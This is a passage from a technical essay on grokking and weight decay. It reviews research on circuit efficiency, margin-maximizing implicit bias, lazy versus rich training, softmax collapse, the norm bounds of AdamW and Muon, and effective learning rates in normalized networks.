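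If that were right, the strength of weight decay would matter in a way that the efficiency theory rules out. But the runs stopped after 150,000 steps, and weaker decay made grokking slower. At λ = 0.1 and the lowest learning rate, small random differences could decide whether a network grokked in time, which seems to reflect the time limit more than a stable state. The smallest training sets had about 2,800 examples, well above the sizes at which Varma and colleagues saw networks eventually generalize. Their ungrokking experiment is a better test of λ because it starts from networks that have already learned the rule.

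The same problem affects a challenge from Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*. They trained transformers to add and subtract modulo 107, and put the critical size at about 25% of the table. With 20%, the networks failed to generalize within 30,000 steps, but they succeeded when also trained by distillation, which meant matching the output probabilities of a network that had already grokked the same operation modulo 113. Distillation worked even without weight decay, and the norm rose throughout. Singh and colleagues conclude that neither weight decay nor a falling norm is essential to grokking.

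That conclusion is fair, but the experiment provides little evidence about the critical size in the efficiency theory. Twenty percent of the table is about 2,300 examples, and Varma and colleagues saw many networks generalize with fewer, after millions of passes. Distillation also gives the network more information about each example than a bare answer does, so it may have sped up the network's search for a rule that was already the more efficient option.

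Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, saw semi-grokking again in transformers of different widths, with eleven runs per setting. A network of width 64 needed about 3,000 examples to generalize almost perfectly, and one of width 32 needed about 4,000. They infer that larger models have smaller critical dataset sizes. The original theory did not predict this pattern, and they observed it but did not derive it. Some of the difference might again be due to speed, but if the pattern is real, extra capacity makes it easier for a network to learn the rule instead of memorizing.

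It also offers an explanation for double descent, the rise and second fall of test error that Hubinger had used to argue that simplicity still matters in large models. With 2,600 examples, accuracy on new pairs improved with width, dropped to zero at widths of about 24 to 40, and then recovered. The narrowest networks couldn't memorize every example, so they could lower their training loss further only by learning the rule. Networks of medium width were able to memorize all the examples and did so. For the widest networks, 2,600 examples were close to the critical dataset size.

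The parameter norm rose when the very narrow networks generalized, whereas it fell during grokking. Parameter scarcity can thus lead to the same rule even if the rule does not have a smaller norm.

### Reallocating the norm

The fall in norm during grokking fits the theory. Kataria compared the norms at memorization and generalization in 14 runs, and the second was typically 42% of the first. This doesn't establish causation. As *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) points out, a network might generalize because its norm has fallen, or its norm might fall because it has found a rule that needs a smaller one.

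Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested this by rescaling the weights after every step to keep their total norm fixed. A small network without normalization layers still grokked modular addition at different fixed norms, so no particular norm was necessary, but the norm affected how long grokking took. Within 15% of the norm at which the network normally grokked, raising the fixed norm by a tenth of that value roughly doubled the time.

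The theory of circuit efficiency is compatible with this result because it depends on how a network divides its norm between circuits. Moving norm from an inefficient circuit to an efficient one produces larger logits and lowers the training loss, even if the total norm stays the same.

*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* instead attributes grokking to the effective learning rate, the learning rate relative to the size of the weights. In its experiments, repeatedly restoring the weights to their original norm led to quick generalization across random seeds. The effective learning rate may well explain the speed of grokking, but a change in speed doesn't obviously explain ungrokking, in which removing some of the training examples makes a network abandon a rule it has learned.

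Test accuracy can also collapse for reasons unrelated to the critical size. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes a network trained without weight decay that stopped generalizing late in training, as its norm kept growing. With a small weight decay of 0.01, test accuracy stayed stable. Ungrokking, by contrast, happens with weight decay on, after the training set has shrunk.

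### When the rule is quicker to learn

The third ingredient, slow learning of the general circuit, implies that a network with room to memorize will skip the memorizing phase if it can learn the rule faster than it can memorize the data. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found this in small transformers trained on half of the table for modular division. They measured how long each network took to learn division and how long it took to memorize an equal amount of random data. Networks that memorized slowly generalized with no delay, even when their estimated capacity was well above what they needed to memorize the training set. Grokking became consistent in larger networks, at a size that correlated with the size at which memorizing became faster than learning the rule.

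Memorization was faster when it used a smaller fraction f of the network's capacity. It took about 12 × exp(11.1f) passes through the data, or roughly 3,100 if the data would fill half the capacity and 21 if they would fill a twentieth. Song and Ye extrapolated these trends to larger tables and predicted that, for primes above about 168, no model of any size would grok consistently. For the primes 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried had a delay in all ten runs. Their measure of generalization time includes any memorization along the way, so it doesn't fully separate the two speeds, but the successful prediction supports the idea of a race between memorization and generalization.

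An overparameterized network can therefore learn a rule without weight decay first having to remove a memorizing circuit. Early in training, the network uses the circuit it learns fastest, even if another circuit is more efficient and therefore better in the long run.

### A proof for large addition tables

Gu and colleagues proved a version of premise 1 for modular addition. They studied networks with one hidden layer and no normalization, using the smallest-norm weights that make the right answer's logit at least 1 higher than every wrong answer's on all the training pairs. The training pairs are a random sample of a fixed share of the addition table. Several solutions can tie for the smallest norm, but as the modulus q grows, even the worst of them approaches 100% accuracy on the remaining pairs.

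The proof has two parts:

1. A trigonometric circuit with about log q frequencies can compute the whole table at a cost proportional to q√(log q). The cost is a product of two matrix norms that determines the smallest possible parameter norm. Every smallest-norm solution must be at least this cheap, since the trigonometric circuit also fits the training pairs.
2. Networks this cheap can make relatively few different patterns of errors. A network that fits the training pairs but gets a sizable share of the table wrong must have all its errors outside the sample. For any one pattern, the probability of that shrinks exponentially with the number of entries in the table, q². This outweighs the number of possible patterns, so for large q it is very unlikely that any of them escapes the sample.

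The theorem formalizes the intuition that memorizing many examples requires a larger weight norm than learning a rule. It doesn't give a critical dataset size for a table as small as 113 by 113, and it doesn't show that training reaches a smallest-norm solution. In experiments by Gu and colleagues, the share of the table that networks needed fell from 33% for modulus 47 to 20% for modulus 211, although the number of examples rose from about 730 to 8,900.

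Gu and colleagues also shuffled the rows, columns and answers of the addition table modulo 97. One shuffled table has 9,118 terms when written as a polynomial, but all 30 networks trained on shuffled tables grokked. The inputs are arbitrary symbols to the network, so shuffling only changes which embedding entry belongs to which symbol and leaves the norm unchanged. A network can therefore have a low norm even when the function it learns has no short formula.

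### Many circuits and imperfect accuracy

Varma and colleagues expect ideas such as efficiency and learning speed to apply to larger models, but they warn that the theory relies on special features of these tasks. Grokking is sudden because there are only two clusters of circuits, memorizing ones that are quick to learn but inefficient and general ones that are slow to learn but efficient. A language model needs circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and these probably have a wide range of speeds and efficiencies, which would make gradual improvement more likely than a single switch.

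They also note that efficiency is less well defined for language modeling, because no circuit predicts every token correctly. Consider a circuit that picks the right one of two answers 80% of the time. Larger logits lower the loss when the circuit is right and raise the loss when it is wrong. The average loss is lowest when the two logits differ by about 1.4, which corresponds to 80% confidence. Beyond that point, larger logits raise the average loss even without weight decay, so logit per unit of norm is no longer a good measure of how much the circuit helps.

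"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" identifies the theory's biggest limitation as the fact that grokking can occur without weight decay. The paper suggests that some implicit bias of gradient descent also favors the general circuit and adds to the effect of weight decay. The theory also doesn't explain why general circuits are slower to learn.

For models trained on varied data, the total number of examples may matter less than the number each rule covers. If a rule covers only a few examples, storing them could be more efficient than computing the rule, however large the rest of the dataset is. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) found evidence consistent with this in a task that required combining two facts. Models generalized sooner when the training set had more combinations per basic fact, but enlarging the dataset while keeping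 that ratio constant made no difference.

Having to memorize data that follows no rule can also hinder a network from learning a rule for other data. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on 3,000 addition examples together with at least 3,000 subtraction examples that had random answers. The networks had to be about 1,570 times larger than when trained on addition alone to generalize on addition. Efficiency alone doesn't predict this, since the rule should still reduce the norm needed to fit the addition examples. Huang and colleagues think a network needs a lot of spare capacity to form the rule while memorizing so much data, and giving each task its own parameters reduced the size required. The factor of 1,570 is rough because they made only three runs per setting. But language models also have to store many facts that don't follow a rule, and if they behave similarly, a shortage of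 parameters could hinder general circuits as well as encourage them.

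## Which norm training keeps small, with and without weight decay

Varma and colleagues suspected that gradient descent has an implicit bias toward efficient circuits even without weight decay. Without decay, a classifier's parameter norm keeps growing after it has fitted its training data, but this is compatible with such a bias because the weights can grow in the direction that produces the largest logits for a given norm.

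### The largest margin and the smallest norm

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes or no according to the sign of the sum. Doubling all the weights changes no answer, so only the direction of the weight vector w matters. One way to compare directions is by their margin, the distance between the boundary (where the sum is zero) and the nearest training example:

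margin = min over n of yₙ(w · xₙ) / ‖w‖

Here xₙ is the nth example and yₙ is its label, either 1 or −1.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, use a small dataset whose nearest examples are (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), both labeled 1, and their mirror images, labeled −1. Weights in the direction (1, 1) have a margin of 1.41, while weights in the direction (1, 0) have a margin of only 0.5. To give every example an output of at least 1 with the right sign, the first direction needs the weights (0.5, 0.5), with a norm of 0.71. The second needs (2, 0), with a norm of 2. In general, a direction with margin γ needs a norm of 1/γ. The classifier with the largest margin is therefore also the one with the smallest norm that separates the data by a fixed amount:

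ŵ = the w with the smallest ‖w‖² such that yₙ(w · xₙ) ≥ 1 for every n

This is close to circuit efficiency. The margin is the output per unit of norm on the hardest training example.

Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent moves toward this classifier without any weight decay, provided that some linear classifier separates the data. With the logistic loss, the standard loss for two possible answers, the weights after t steps are

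w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The reason is that an example with a large correct output z contributes a gradient of about e^(−z). An example with an output of 10 then contributes about 150 times as much as one with an output of 15. The examples nearest the boundary soon supply almost all of the gradient, and the weights grow in the direction that raises their outputs.

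If the steps are small enough, the starting weights and the learning rate don't affect the final direction. As the strength of an L2 penalty approaches zero, training with it leads to the same classifier, a result that Soudry and colleagues credit to Rosset and colleagues (2004). So for linear classifiers, a tiny weight decay and no weight decay lead to the same solution.

The drift is extremely slow, however. The first term grows like log t and the second doesn't grow, so the error in the direction shrinks like 1/log t. Halving the error therefore means squaring the number of steps. If reaching a given error takes a thousand steps, halving it takes a million, and halving it again takes a trillion. The training loss falls much faster, like 1/t, so it is already tiny while the direction is still changing.

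Soudry and colleagues saw similar behavior in an image network trained on CIFAR-10 without weight decay, a case their theorem doesn't cover. Between passes 50 and 4,000 through the data, the norm of the network's last layer doubled and its error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, with almost all of the drop coming by pass 400. The held-out loss more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18, because larger logits increase the loss on each remaining mistake.

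This slow drift can delay generalization even in a linear model. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) studies a linear model with a bias term b, a constant added to the weighted sum, on data whose best boundary passes through the origin. If the two classes have unequal numbers of examples near the boundary, b settles at a nonzero value, which leaves the boundary |b|/‖w‖ away from the origin. That distance shrinks only because the norm ‖w‖ keeps growing, so the model keeps improving on new examples long after it has fitted the training set.

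### The extension to deep networks

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved a weaker version for deep networks. It needs several conditions:

- The network is homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its output by c^κ. Feed-forward and convolutional networks with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) qualify if they have no bias terms.
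- The loss falls off exponentially as the correct logit grows, as the standard classification losses do.
- At some point, the training loss gets low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly.
- The steps are infinitely small. For ordinary gradient descent with small steps, the output must also vary smoothly with the weights, which rules out ReLU.

The normalized margin is the smallest gap between the right logit and the highest wrong one, divided by ‖w‖^κ. Lyu and Li showed that once the network has fitted the data, a smoothed version of this margin never decreases, and its difference from the exact margin shrinks to zero as training continues. The direction of the weights approaches a solution that satisfies the first-order (KKT) conditions for having the smallest norm at a fixed margin. Any such solution is optimal in a linear model but may not be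 in a deep network, and Lyu and Li note that it is easy to construct cases where gradient descent doesn't reach the largest margin.

Gu and colleagues' proof for large addition tables concerned the same kind of problem, finding the smallest-norm network that separates the training answers by a fixed amount. If gradient descent solved that problem exactly, it would find the general rule without weight decay. Lyu and Li's proof does not establish that gradient descent finds this rule, because a memorizing network might also satisfy the first-order conditions.

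Lyu and Li's experiments also suggest that the normalized margin of deep networks grows slowly. A network trained on the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST at a constant learning rate reached a normalized margin of about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data. When Lyu and Li raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012, but by then the loss was below 10^(−800).

### An early bias and a late one

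In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) argue that a network can memorize before it drifts toward an efficient solution because the implicit bias of training is different early on.

When a network starts with large weights, a very small change in their direction changes the outputs enough to fit the training data. For such small changes, the network is nearly linear in its weights:

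f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

Here w₀ is the vector of starting weights and ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The gradient at w₀ acts as a fixed set of features, which training combines but doesn't change. Researchers call this lazy learning, and call it rich learning when the features change.

Lyu and colleagues analyzed homogeneous networks with a large starting weight scale α and a small weight decay λ. Decay shrinks the weights to about αe^(−λt) after time t, while their direction hardly changes. Learning stays lazy until the scale has dropped to about 1, at time (log α)/λ. Around then, the network moves quickly from close to the best lazy solution to one that satisfies the first-order conditions for the smallest norm. This switch is short compared with the wait before it, which would explain why grokking looks so sudden.

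In another experiment, a two-layer network learned to add modulo 97 by gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.002 and a weight decay of λ = 0.0001. Decay alone would take 5 million steps to shrink the weights by a factor of e at these settings. The network fitted its training examples within about a million steps and generalized after roughly 10 million. Larger starting weights lengthened the delay, as the theory predicts. Without weight decay, the network still generalized perfectly in the end, but its test accuracy rose gradually. Weight decay seems to have sharpened the transition here without changing the final result.

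In this account, the late solution still wins because it has a small norm. But Lyu and colleagues also show that a small norm can be harmful. They studied a model in which each input k has the effective weight u_k² − v_k², where u_k and v_k are the trained parameters. For an effective weight of size s, the smallest possible sum of squared parameters is s. Penalizing the squared parameters therefore penalizes the sum of the absolute effective weights, which favors using few inputs. When only 3 of 100,000 inputs determined the label, the model first memorized its 256 examples and later generalized perfectly. When the label instead depended on a random direction involving all the inputs, the model showed what they call misgrokking, in which test accuracy first reached 100% and then fell to nearly 50%, which is chance.

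So a small parameter norm helps generalization when the architecture can express the true rule with small weights, as it can for the modular tasks. A small norm isn't in itself a sign of good generalization.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin, 2026) also retains a role for weight decay. It gives a sufficient condition for delayed generalization in a broad class of networks trained with squared error. The training error becomes small first, while the network's predictions still vary too much between training examples. If the weights stay long enough near solutions that fit the data, this variation falls too.

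### Lazy and rich learning without weight decay

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, found grokking in cases where the norm increased during training. In one case, they trained a two-layer network to add modulo 23 on 90% of the addition table, using squared error, plain gradient descent and no weight decay.

Kumar and colleagues' main example is a network that learns the square of one hidden combination of D inputs. A lazy learner needs about D² examples, whereas a network that adapts its features needs about D. When the number of examples is between these two, the network can fit its training data lazily but generalizes only after its features have changed. They found that the test loss first rose, as the network fitted the data with a linear function, and later fell as its weights aligned with the hidden combination.

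Kumar and colleagues tested the explanation by multiplying the network's output by a constant. A large constant lengthened the delay because it makes learning lazier: smaller changes in the weights can fit the data. A small constant removed the delay, including in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied, trained with AdamW. *Omnigrok* had shown that enlarging the starting weights could induce grokking on MNIST. Kumar and colleagues eliminated this grokking by scaling down the output, without changing the norm of those weights.

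*Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) lists larger targets, smaller inputs and smaller starting weights as other ways to get the same effect. All of them reduce the size of the initial weights or outputs relative to the targets, so the network has to change its features to fit the data. On this view, grokking results largely from a poor choice of starting scale.

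These experiments are strong evidence against the claim that a falling norm makes networks generalize. Generalization also came with rapid increases in the norm, along with bursts of instability, in work by Thilak and colleagues (2022) cited in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*

These results leave open which of the solutions that fit the data a network reaches once its features can change. The margin theorems don't apply to squared error, which a network can reduce to zero with finite weights. In the lazy phase, gradient descent finds the solution closest to the starting weights, so it keeps the distance from those weights small, rather than the norm. Kumar and colleagues suggest that weight decay might push a network out of this phase by forcing its features to change, and Boursier and colleagues likewise interpret it as triggering or speeding up the transition.

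### When rounding errors stop training

Some networks may fail to grok without weight decay because computer arithmetic has limited precision, according to *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025).

The softmax, the formula that turns logits into probabilities, divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. If there are two answers and the right answer's logit is higher by z, the right answer's probability is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). In the 32-bit arithmetic common in machine learning, 1 + e^(−z) rounds to exactly 1 once z exceeds about 17. The computed loss is then zero, and the right answer's logit no longer receives a gradient. The paper calls this softmax collapse.

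The simplest remedy is to compute the softmax in 64-bit precision, which raises the limit on z to about 37. Another is StableMax, a softer version of the softmax that avoids such extreme terms. With these remedies, feed-forward networks and transformers generalized on all the common grokking tasks, and with StableMax they did so without any regularization. The paper concludes that neither weight decay nor a falling norm is necessary for grokking.

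This fits well with the margin theorems. Without weight decay, the drift toward the largest margin depends on gradients from examples whose loss is already tiny, and rounding removes those gradients. The loss of 10^(−800) in Lyu and Li's experiment is far below the smallest positive number that 64-bit arithmetic can represent. Weight decay would then help partly by keeping the logits small enough for training to continue. That replaces the norm explanation's account of weight decay, but a bias toward efficient circuits could still determine what the network learns once training continues.

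### A rule that needs larger weights

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, prove that delayed generalization can occur with λ = 0 in a model simple enough to solve. Each input contains one core feature, which equals the label multiplied by a small number ε, and d noise features that have nothing to do with the label. The model's output is

f = uv · (core feature) + w · (noise features)

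where u, v and the vector w are trained with squared error. Using the core feature is the general rule. The noise features allow the model to memorize, because with a limited number of examples they correlate with the labels by chance.

The noise weights adjust quickly, and training accuracy rises early. The core weights learn slowly because the core feature is weak and because the gradient on u is proportional to v, and vice versa. With n examples, their timescale is

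1 / (2ε(1 − d/n))

In one experiment, n was 400, d was 360 and ε was 0.01, which gives a timescale of 500. Halving ε doubles the timescale. Starting with a smaller product uv also lengthens the delay, by an amount proportional to the logarithm of the reduction.

In this model, the rule needs a larger weight norm than fitting the labels with noise features. For the core feature to produce the whole output, uv must be 100, so u and v are each about 10 and their squared norm is about 200. The noise weights that best fit the training labels have a squared norm of only about 9. Training still moves toward the rule because 360 noise features can't fit 400 labels exactly, and only the core feature can remove the remaining error.

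Weight decay therefore works against generalization. In the same experiment, the core feature's final share of the output is 1 − 1,000λ, or zero if that is negative. A test accuracy of 95% requires a share of about 83%, so the model can't reach it if λ is above roughly 0.00017. In the run with λ = 0.001, the model never generalized. With a core feature ten times as strong, it did generalize at that setting, because the rule then required smaller weights.

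Gning and Dohmatob's explanation replaces the one based on norm. It reverses premise 1, that general circuits need less norm, and attributes the pressure to generalize to a shortage of parameters. They proved the delay only when there are fewer noise features than examples. With more noise features, the model can memorize every label, and their analysis predicts that it stays at chance on new examples. Their model also has its useful feature from the start, whereas a network learning modular addition has to construct one. Their result therefore doesn't undermine the efficiency measurements on modular addition, but it shows that delayed generalization alone is not evidence that a rule has a small norm.

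### Adam favors a different norm

The margin theorems concern gradient descent and the Euclidean norm. Other optimizers can favor other solutions, even for a single training example. Suppose a linear model has two weights that start at zero, the inputs are 1 and 3, and training continues until the output is 1. The gradient is always proportional to (1, 3), but three methods use it differently:

| Method | What it does at each step | Final weights | What it keeps smallest |
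|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Moves along the gradient | (0.1, 0.3) | Sum of squared weights |
| Sign descent | Moves every weight by the same amount | (0.25, 0.25) | Largest absolute weight |
| Coordinate descent | Moves only the weight with the largest gradient | (0, 0.33) | Sum of absolute weights |

Adam divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's typical size, so it behaves much like sign descent. Xie and Li (2024) describe it as a smoothed version of sign descent in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*. Adam should therefore favor a small maximum weight magnitude over a small Euclidean norm.

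Soudry and colleagues confirmed that Adam differs from gradient descent by training a classifier with each method on their small dataset, after multiplying the second input feature by 20. Both classifiers labeled every example correctly, but after 2 million passes Adam's still pointed in a different direction from the classifier with the largest Euclidean margin. They also report, from follow-up work, that with AdaGrad, a related method, the classifier's final direction can depend on the starting point and the step size.

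The choice of norm could change which circuit counts as efficient. A hundred weights of 0.1 have the same Euclidean norm as a single weight of 1, but their largest weight is ten times smaller. Sign descent should thus favor circuits that spread their computation over many weights, as the trigonometric algorithm does, but memorizing circuits may do this too. Varma and colleagues measured efficiency with the Euclidean norm in networks trained with AdamW, so we can't infer from their results whether the general circuit is also more efficient when measured by its largest weight, which Adam tends to keep small.

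### The 1/λ bounds of AdamW and Muon

AdamW adds a pull toward zero, which limits the size of each weight. Suppose Adam's normalized update is at most 1, so a step moves a weight by at most the learning rate η. Decay with coefficient λ shrinks a weight W by ηλ|W| per step. At |W| = 1/λ, the shrinkage is η, which cancels the largest possible update. A weight below this size can't grow past it, and a larger one shrinks toward it.

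Xie and Li turned this into a theorem about what AdamW optimizes. If training uses the whole dataset at every step and the weights converge, they converge to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for this problem:

minimize L(w) subject to |w_i| ≤ 1/λ for every weight i

The learning rate must never increase, and its sum over all steps must be infinite. Adam's average of past gradients must also not reach further back than its average of their squares. Xie and Li give a counterexample in which AdamW violates this last condition and converges to a different point.

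With the usual λ of 0.1, the bound is 10. Under a common initialization rule, weights in a layer with 4,096 inputs start at a typical size of about 0.02, which is 500 times smaller than the bound. Even if every update pushed a weight in the same direction at full size, the weight would need about 33,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003 to get 63% of the way to the bound. Real gradients change direction from batch to batch, so few weights are likely to get close to it.

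With Muon, weight decay sets a similar bound, but on the singular values of a weight matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches inputs in different directions. Muon sets all the nonzero singular values of its update to 1, so by the same argument as before, weight decay keeps the weights' singular values at or below 1/λ. Apte proved this for a simple quadratic loss and showed that Muon doesn't reach the loss's minimum if it lies outside this bound.

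This bound may be much tighter than AdamW's. A random 4,096-by-4,096 matrix with entries of about 0.02 has a largest singular value of about 2.6, roughly a quarter of the limit of 10 at λ = 0.1. Apte notes that singular values above 1/λ can arise in the feed-forward blocks of transformers. But common versions of Muon multiply the update by 0.2 times the square root of the matrix's larger dimension, without changing the decay term. For this matrix that factor is 12.8, which loosens the bound from 10 to 128.

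The bounds are a poor basis for premise 2, that training pushes the norm down. If all the weights stay below 1/λ, Xie and Li's conditions only require the gradient of the ordinary loss to be zero. A memorizing circuit and a general one can both meet that requirement, so the bound gives no reason to prefer either. The bound would affect the choice between them if a network could separate its training data perfectly and trained for long enough, because its weights would then grow until some reached the limit. Language models can't predict every token of their training text with certainty, so enlarging their weights indefinitely doesn't keep reducing the loss in the same way.

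The remaining effect is the pull toward zero during training, which acts on weights of every size. At λ = 0.1, the pull on a weight of 0.02 is equivalent to a normalized gradient of 0.002. The weight keeps its size only if its gradient updates, averaged over many steps, push it away from zero at least that strongly. This can easily happen if many batches push it in that direction, but if its updates mostly cancel out, the weight will shrink.

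The grokking experiments show that this pull can matter far inside the bound. In the runs by Truong and colleagues at λ = 1, the bound allowed every weight to be as large as 1. The squared norm was already far below that limit when the network had memorized its data, and it still fell by nine tenths afterwards. Premise 2 therefore holds for AdamW if it means only that weight decay steadily shrinks weights that the gradients don't sustain. It doesn't follow that AdamW finds the solution with the smallest norm, Euclidean or otherwise.

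## Normalization layers and what weight decay still constrains

Weight decay can favor general circuits only if premise 3 also holds, meaning that shrinking the weights changes what the network computes and not only how fast it learns. This is true of networks without normalization layers, such as the one Nanda and colleagues analyzed. But language models contain many of these layers, which can cancel the effect of shrinking the weights.

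### Why the scale of a layer can cancel out

Suppose a layer receives a single number and has two neurons, with weights 3 and 4. If the input is 2, their outputs are 6 and 8. RMSNorm, a normalization layer common in language models, divides a list of numbers by their root mean square, which is 7.07 here, so the next layer receives 0.85 and 1.13. Halving both weights halves the outputs to 3 and 4 and their root mean square to 3.54, so the next layer still receives 0.85 and 1.13.

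This property is called scale invariance. If w is the vector of the layer's weights and L the loss, then

L(cw) = L(w) for every c > 0

Two facts about the gradient follow:

1. Changing c doesn't change the loss, so the derivative with respect to c is zero. At c = 1 this gives w · ∇L(w) = 0, which means that the gradient is perpendicular to the weights. For the weights (3, 4), it must point along (4, −3) or in the opposite direction.
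2. Differentiating both sides with respect to w gives ∇L(cw) = ∇L(w)/c. Halving the weights doubles the gradient.

Weight decay shortens the weight vector without turning it, so the layer's normalized output doesn't change. A gradient step is perpendicular to the vector, so it turns the vector and makes it slightly longer. Without decay, gradient descent therefore keeps lengthening the weights.

The length of the weight vector w still affects how far each step turns it. A gradient step of length 0.5 turns the vector (3, 4), which has length 5, by about 6 degrees. Halving the weights doubles the gradient, so the step has length 1 and turns a vector of length 2.5 by about 22 degrees. Adam largely removes the effect of the gradient's size, so its step would still have length 0.5 and would turn the smaller vector by about 11 degrees. For small steps with learning rate η, the turn is proportional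 to η/‖w‖² in gradient descent and to η/‖w‖ in Adam. These ratios are the effective learning rates, and weight decay raises them by keeping ‖w‖ small.

### From penalty to learning rate

Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, concluded that an L2 penalty has "no regularizing effect" on normalized layers. The penalty still helps training, because without it the weights keep growing and the effective learning rate falls toward zero. Under stochastic gradient descent with learning rate η and penalty strength λ, the weights eventually settle at a length proportional to (η/λ)^(1/4), so the effective learning rate is proportional to √(ηλ). In an image network trained on CIFAR-10, test error was roughly the same for combinations of η and λ with the same effective learning rate. When van Laarhoven rescaled the weights to length 1 after every update, λ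 had almost no effect unless it was large.

In *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on an image network with normalization in every layer except the last. Weight decay raised its accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, from 73.61% to 77.73%. Decaying only the last layer, where decay limits the function directly, made no apparent difference. Decaying only the normalized layers produced most of the gain. The team then trained without decay but, after every pass, rescaled each layer's weights to the norm they had in the run with decay. This recovered almost all of the gain, and adding decay to the last layer recovered the rest.

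Decay may still influence which solution training finds, because a higher effective learning rate makes training noisier, and the noise may favor solutions that generalize better. The other two mechanisms that Zhang and colleagues identified involve K-FAC, an optimizer that uses estimates of the loss's curvature. In one of them, decay does constrain the function, because one version of K-FAC with decay penalizes how strongly a linear network's outputs respond to changes in its inputs. So the effect of decay depends on the optimizer as well as the architecture.

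*Norm matters* (2018) instead left the weight norms alone and corrected only the learning rate. With this correction, an image network trained without weight decay had about the same accuracy throughout training as one trained with it.

Li and Arora (2019), in *An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning*, proved that a growing learning rate can exactly replace weight decay in a fully scale-invariant network trained by stochastic gradient descent. If the original run uses a constant learning rate η and weight decay λ, a run without decay computes the same function at every step when its learning rate grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ηλ)² per step, apart from a small correction at the start. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the learning rate doubles about every 7,000 steps. The weights grow exponentially, but the update steps grow with them. With momentum, the equivalent schedule for a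 standard image network raised the learning rate by about 48% in every pass through the data, and training worked.

For AdamW, Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, calculated where the balance lies if noise dominates the gradients. Over time, each step adds about η²C to the squared norm, where C is the number of weights, while decay multiplies the squared norm by (1 − ηλ)². The two effects balance when

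‖w‖ ≈ √(ηC / 2λ)

With a learning rate of η = 0.0003 and weight decay of λ = 0.1, the typical weight is about 0.04, far below AdamW's upper bound of 10. With Adam's usual momentum setting of 0.9, the weight vector turns by about 0.1 degrees per step. Kosson and colleagues call this state rotational equilibrium. In this idealized case, neither the norm nor the rotation depends on what the weights compute, so under decay a matrix that stores answers has the same typical weight size as one that implements a rule.

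Measured rotations in real networks agreed well with the predictions. To test whether rotation alone could explain the benefit of decay, Kosson and colleagues held the norms constant and set the average rotation directly. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.18 with AdamW, 3.21 without decay, and 3.18 with controlled rotation.

AdamW may outperform Adam with an L2 penalty because it balances learning speeds across layers, not because it applies a better penalty. Under the L2 penalty, the weights in some layers of an image network rotated about 30 times as fast as those in others, and enforcing equal rotation roughly closed the gap in accuracy.

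Strong weight decay can make normalized layers unstable. *Weight-norm Criticality* (Li, Zhou and Xu, 2026) shows that halving scale-invariant weights quadruples the curvature of the loss with respect to those weights, so a step that used to be safe can overshoot. In a transformer with 187 million parameters, raising λ from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1 made spikes in the training loss more frequent. Small image networks had similar spikes only when they used normalization.

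### Matching loss curves in language models

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test for language models in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained models with learning rates that rose, fell or oscillated. After every step, they rescaled each weight matrix so that the ratio of learning rate to norm followed the same schedule as in a reference run. The runs in each comparison started from the same weights and used the data in the same order, so only the learning rate and the norm differed.

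In each of 26 comparisons, the loss curves nearly coincided, with an average gap below 0.005. The models had about 100 million to 1 billion parameters and included standard transformers, mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each token) and models with a more efficient form of attention. The curves also matched across three text collections and three optimizers, including AdamW and Muon.

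| Difference between the runs | Average gap in training loss |
|---|---|
| Learning rate and norm, with the same effective learning rate (median of 26) | 0.0025 |
| λ = 0 instead of 0.1, with the learning rate adjusted to match | 0.0048 |
| Random starting weights | 0.0111 |
| Order of the training data | 0.0162 |

The second row concerns weight decay. Removing decay substantially changed the loss curve at the original learning rate. When Liu and colleagues instead raised the learning rate as the weights grew, to a peak of about 0.04, the curve followed that of the run with λ = 0.1 throughout training. The reverse adjustment also worked. The last two rows show how much repeated runs of one 124-million-parameter model normally differ.

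The effective learning rate also explains why weight decay often raises the loss at first and lowers it later. Decay limits the growth of the norm, which keeps the effective learning rate higher, so the model learns faster but its weights also accumulate more noise. The noise fades when the learning rate falls near the end of training, which reveals the earlier progress. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues matched the weight norm of a run with λ = 0.3 early in training, then let the norm grow faster than in that run. The final loss was lower than with weight decay, which is good evidence against the idea that a smaller norm is beneficial in itself.

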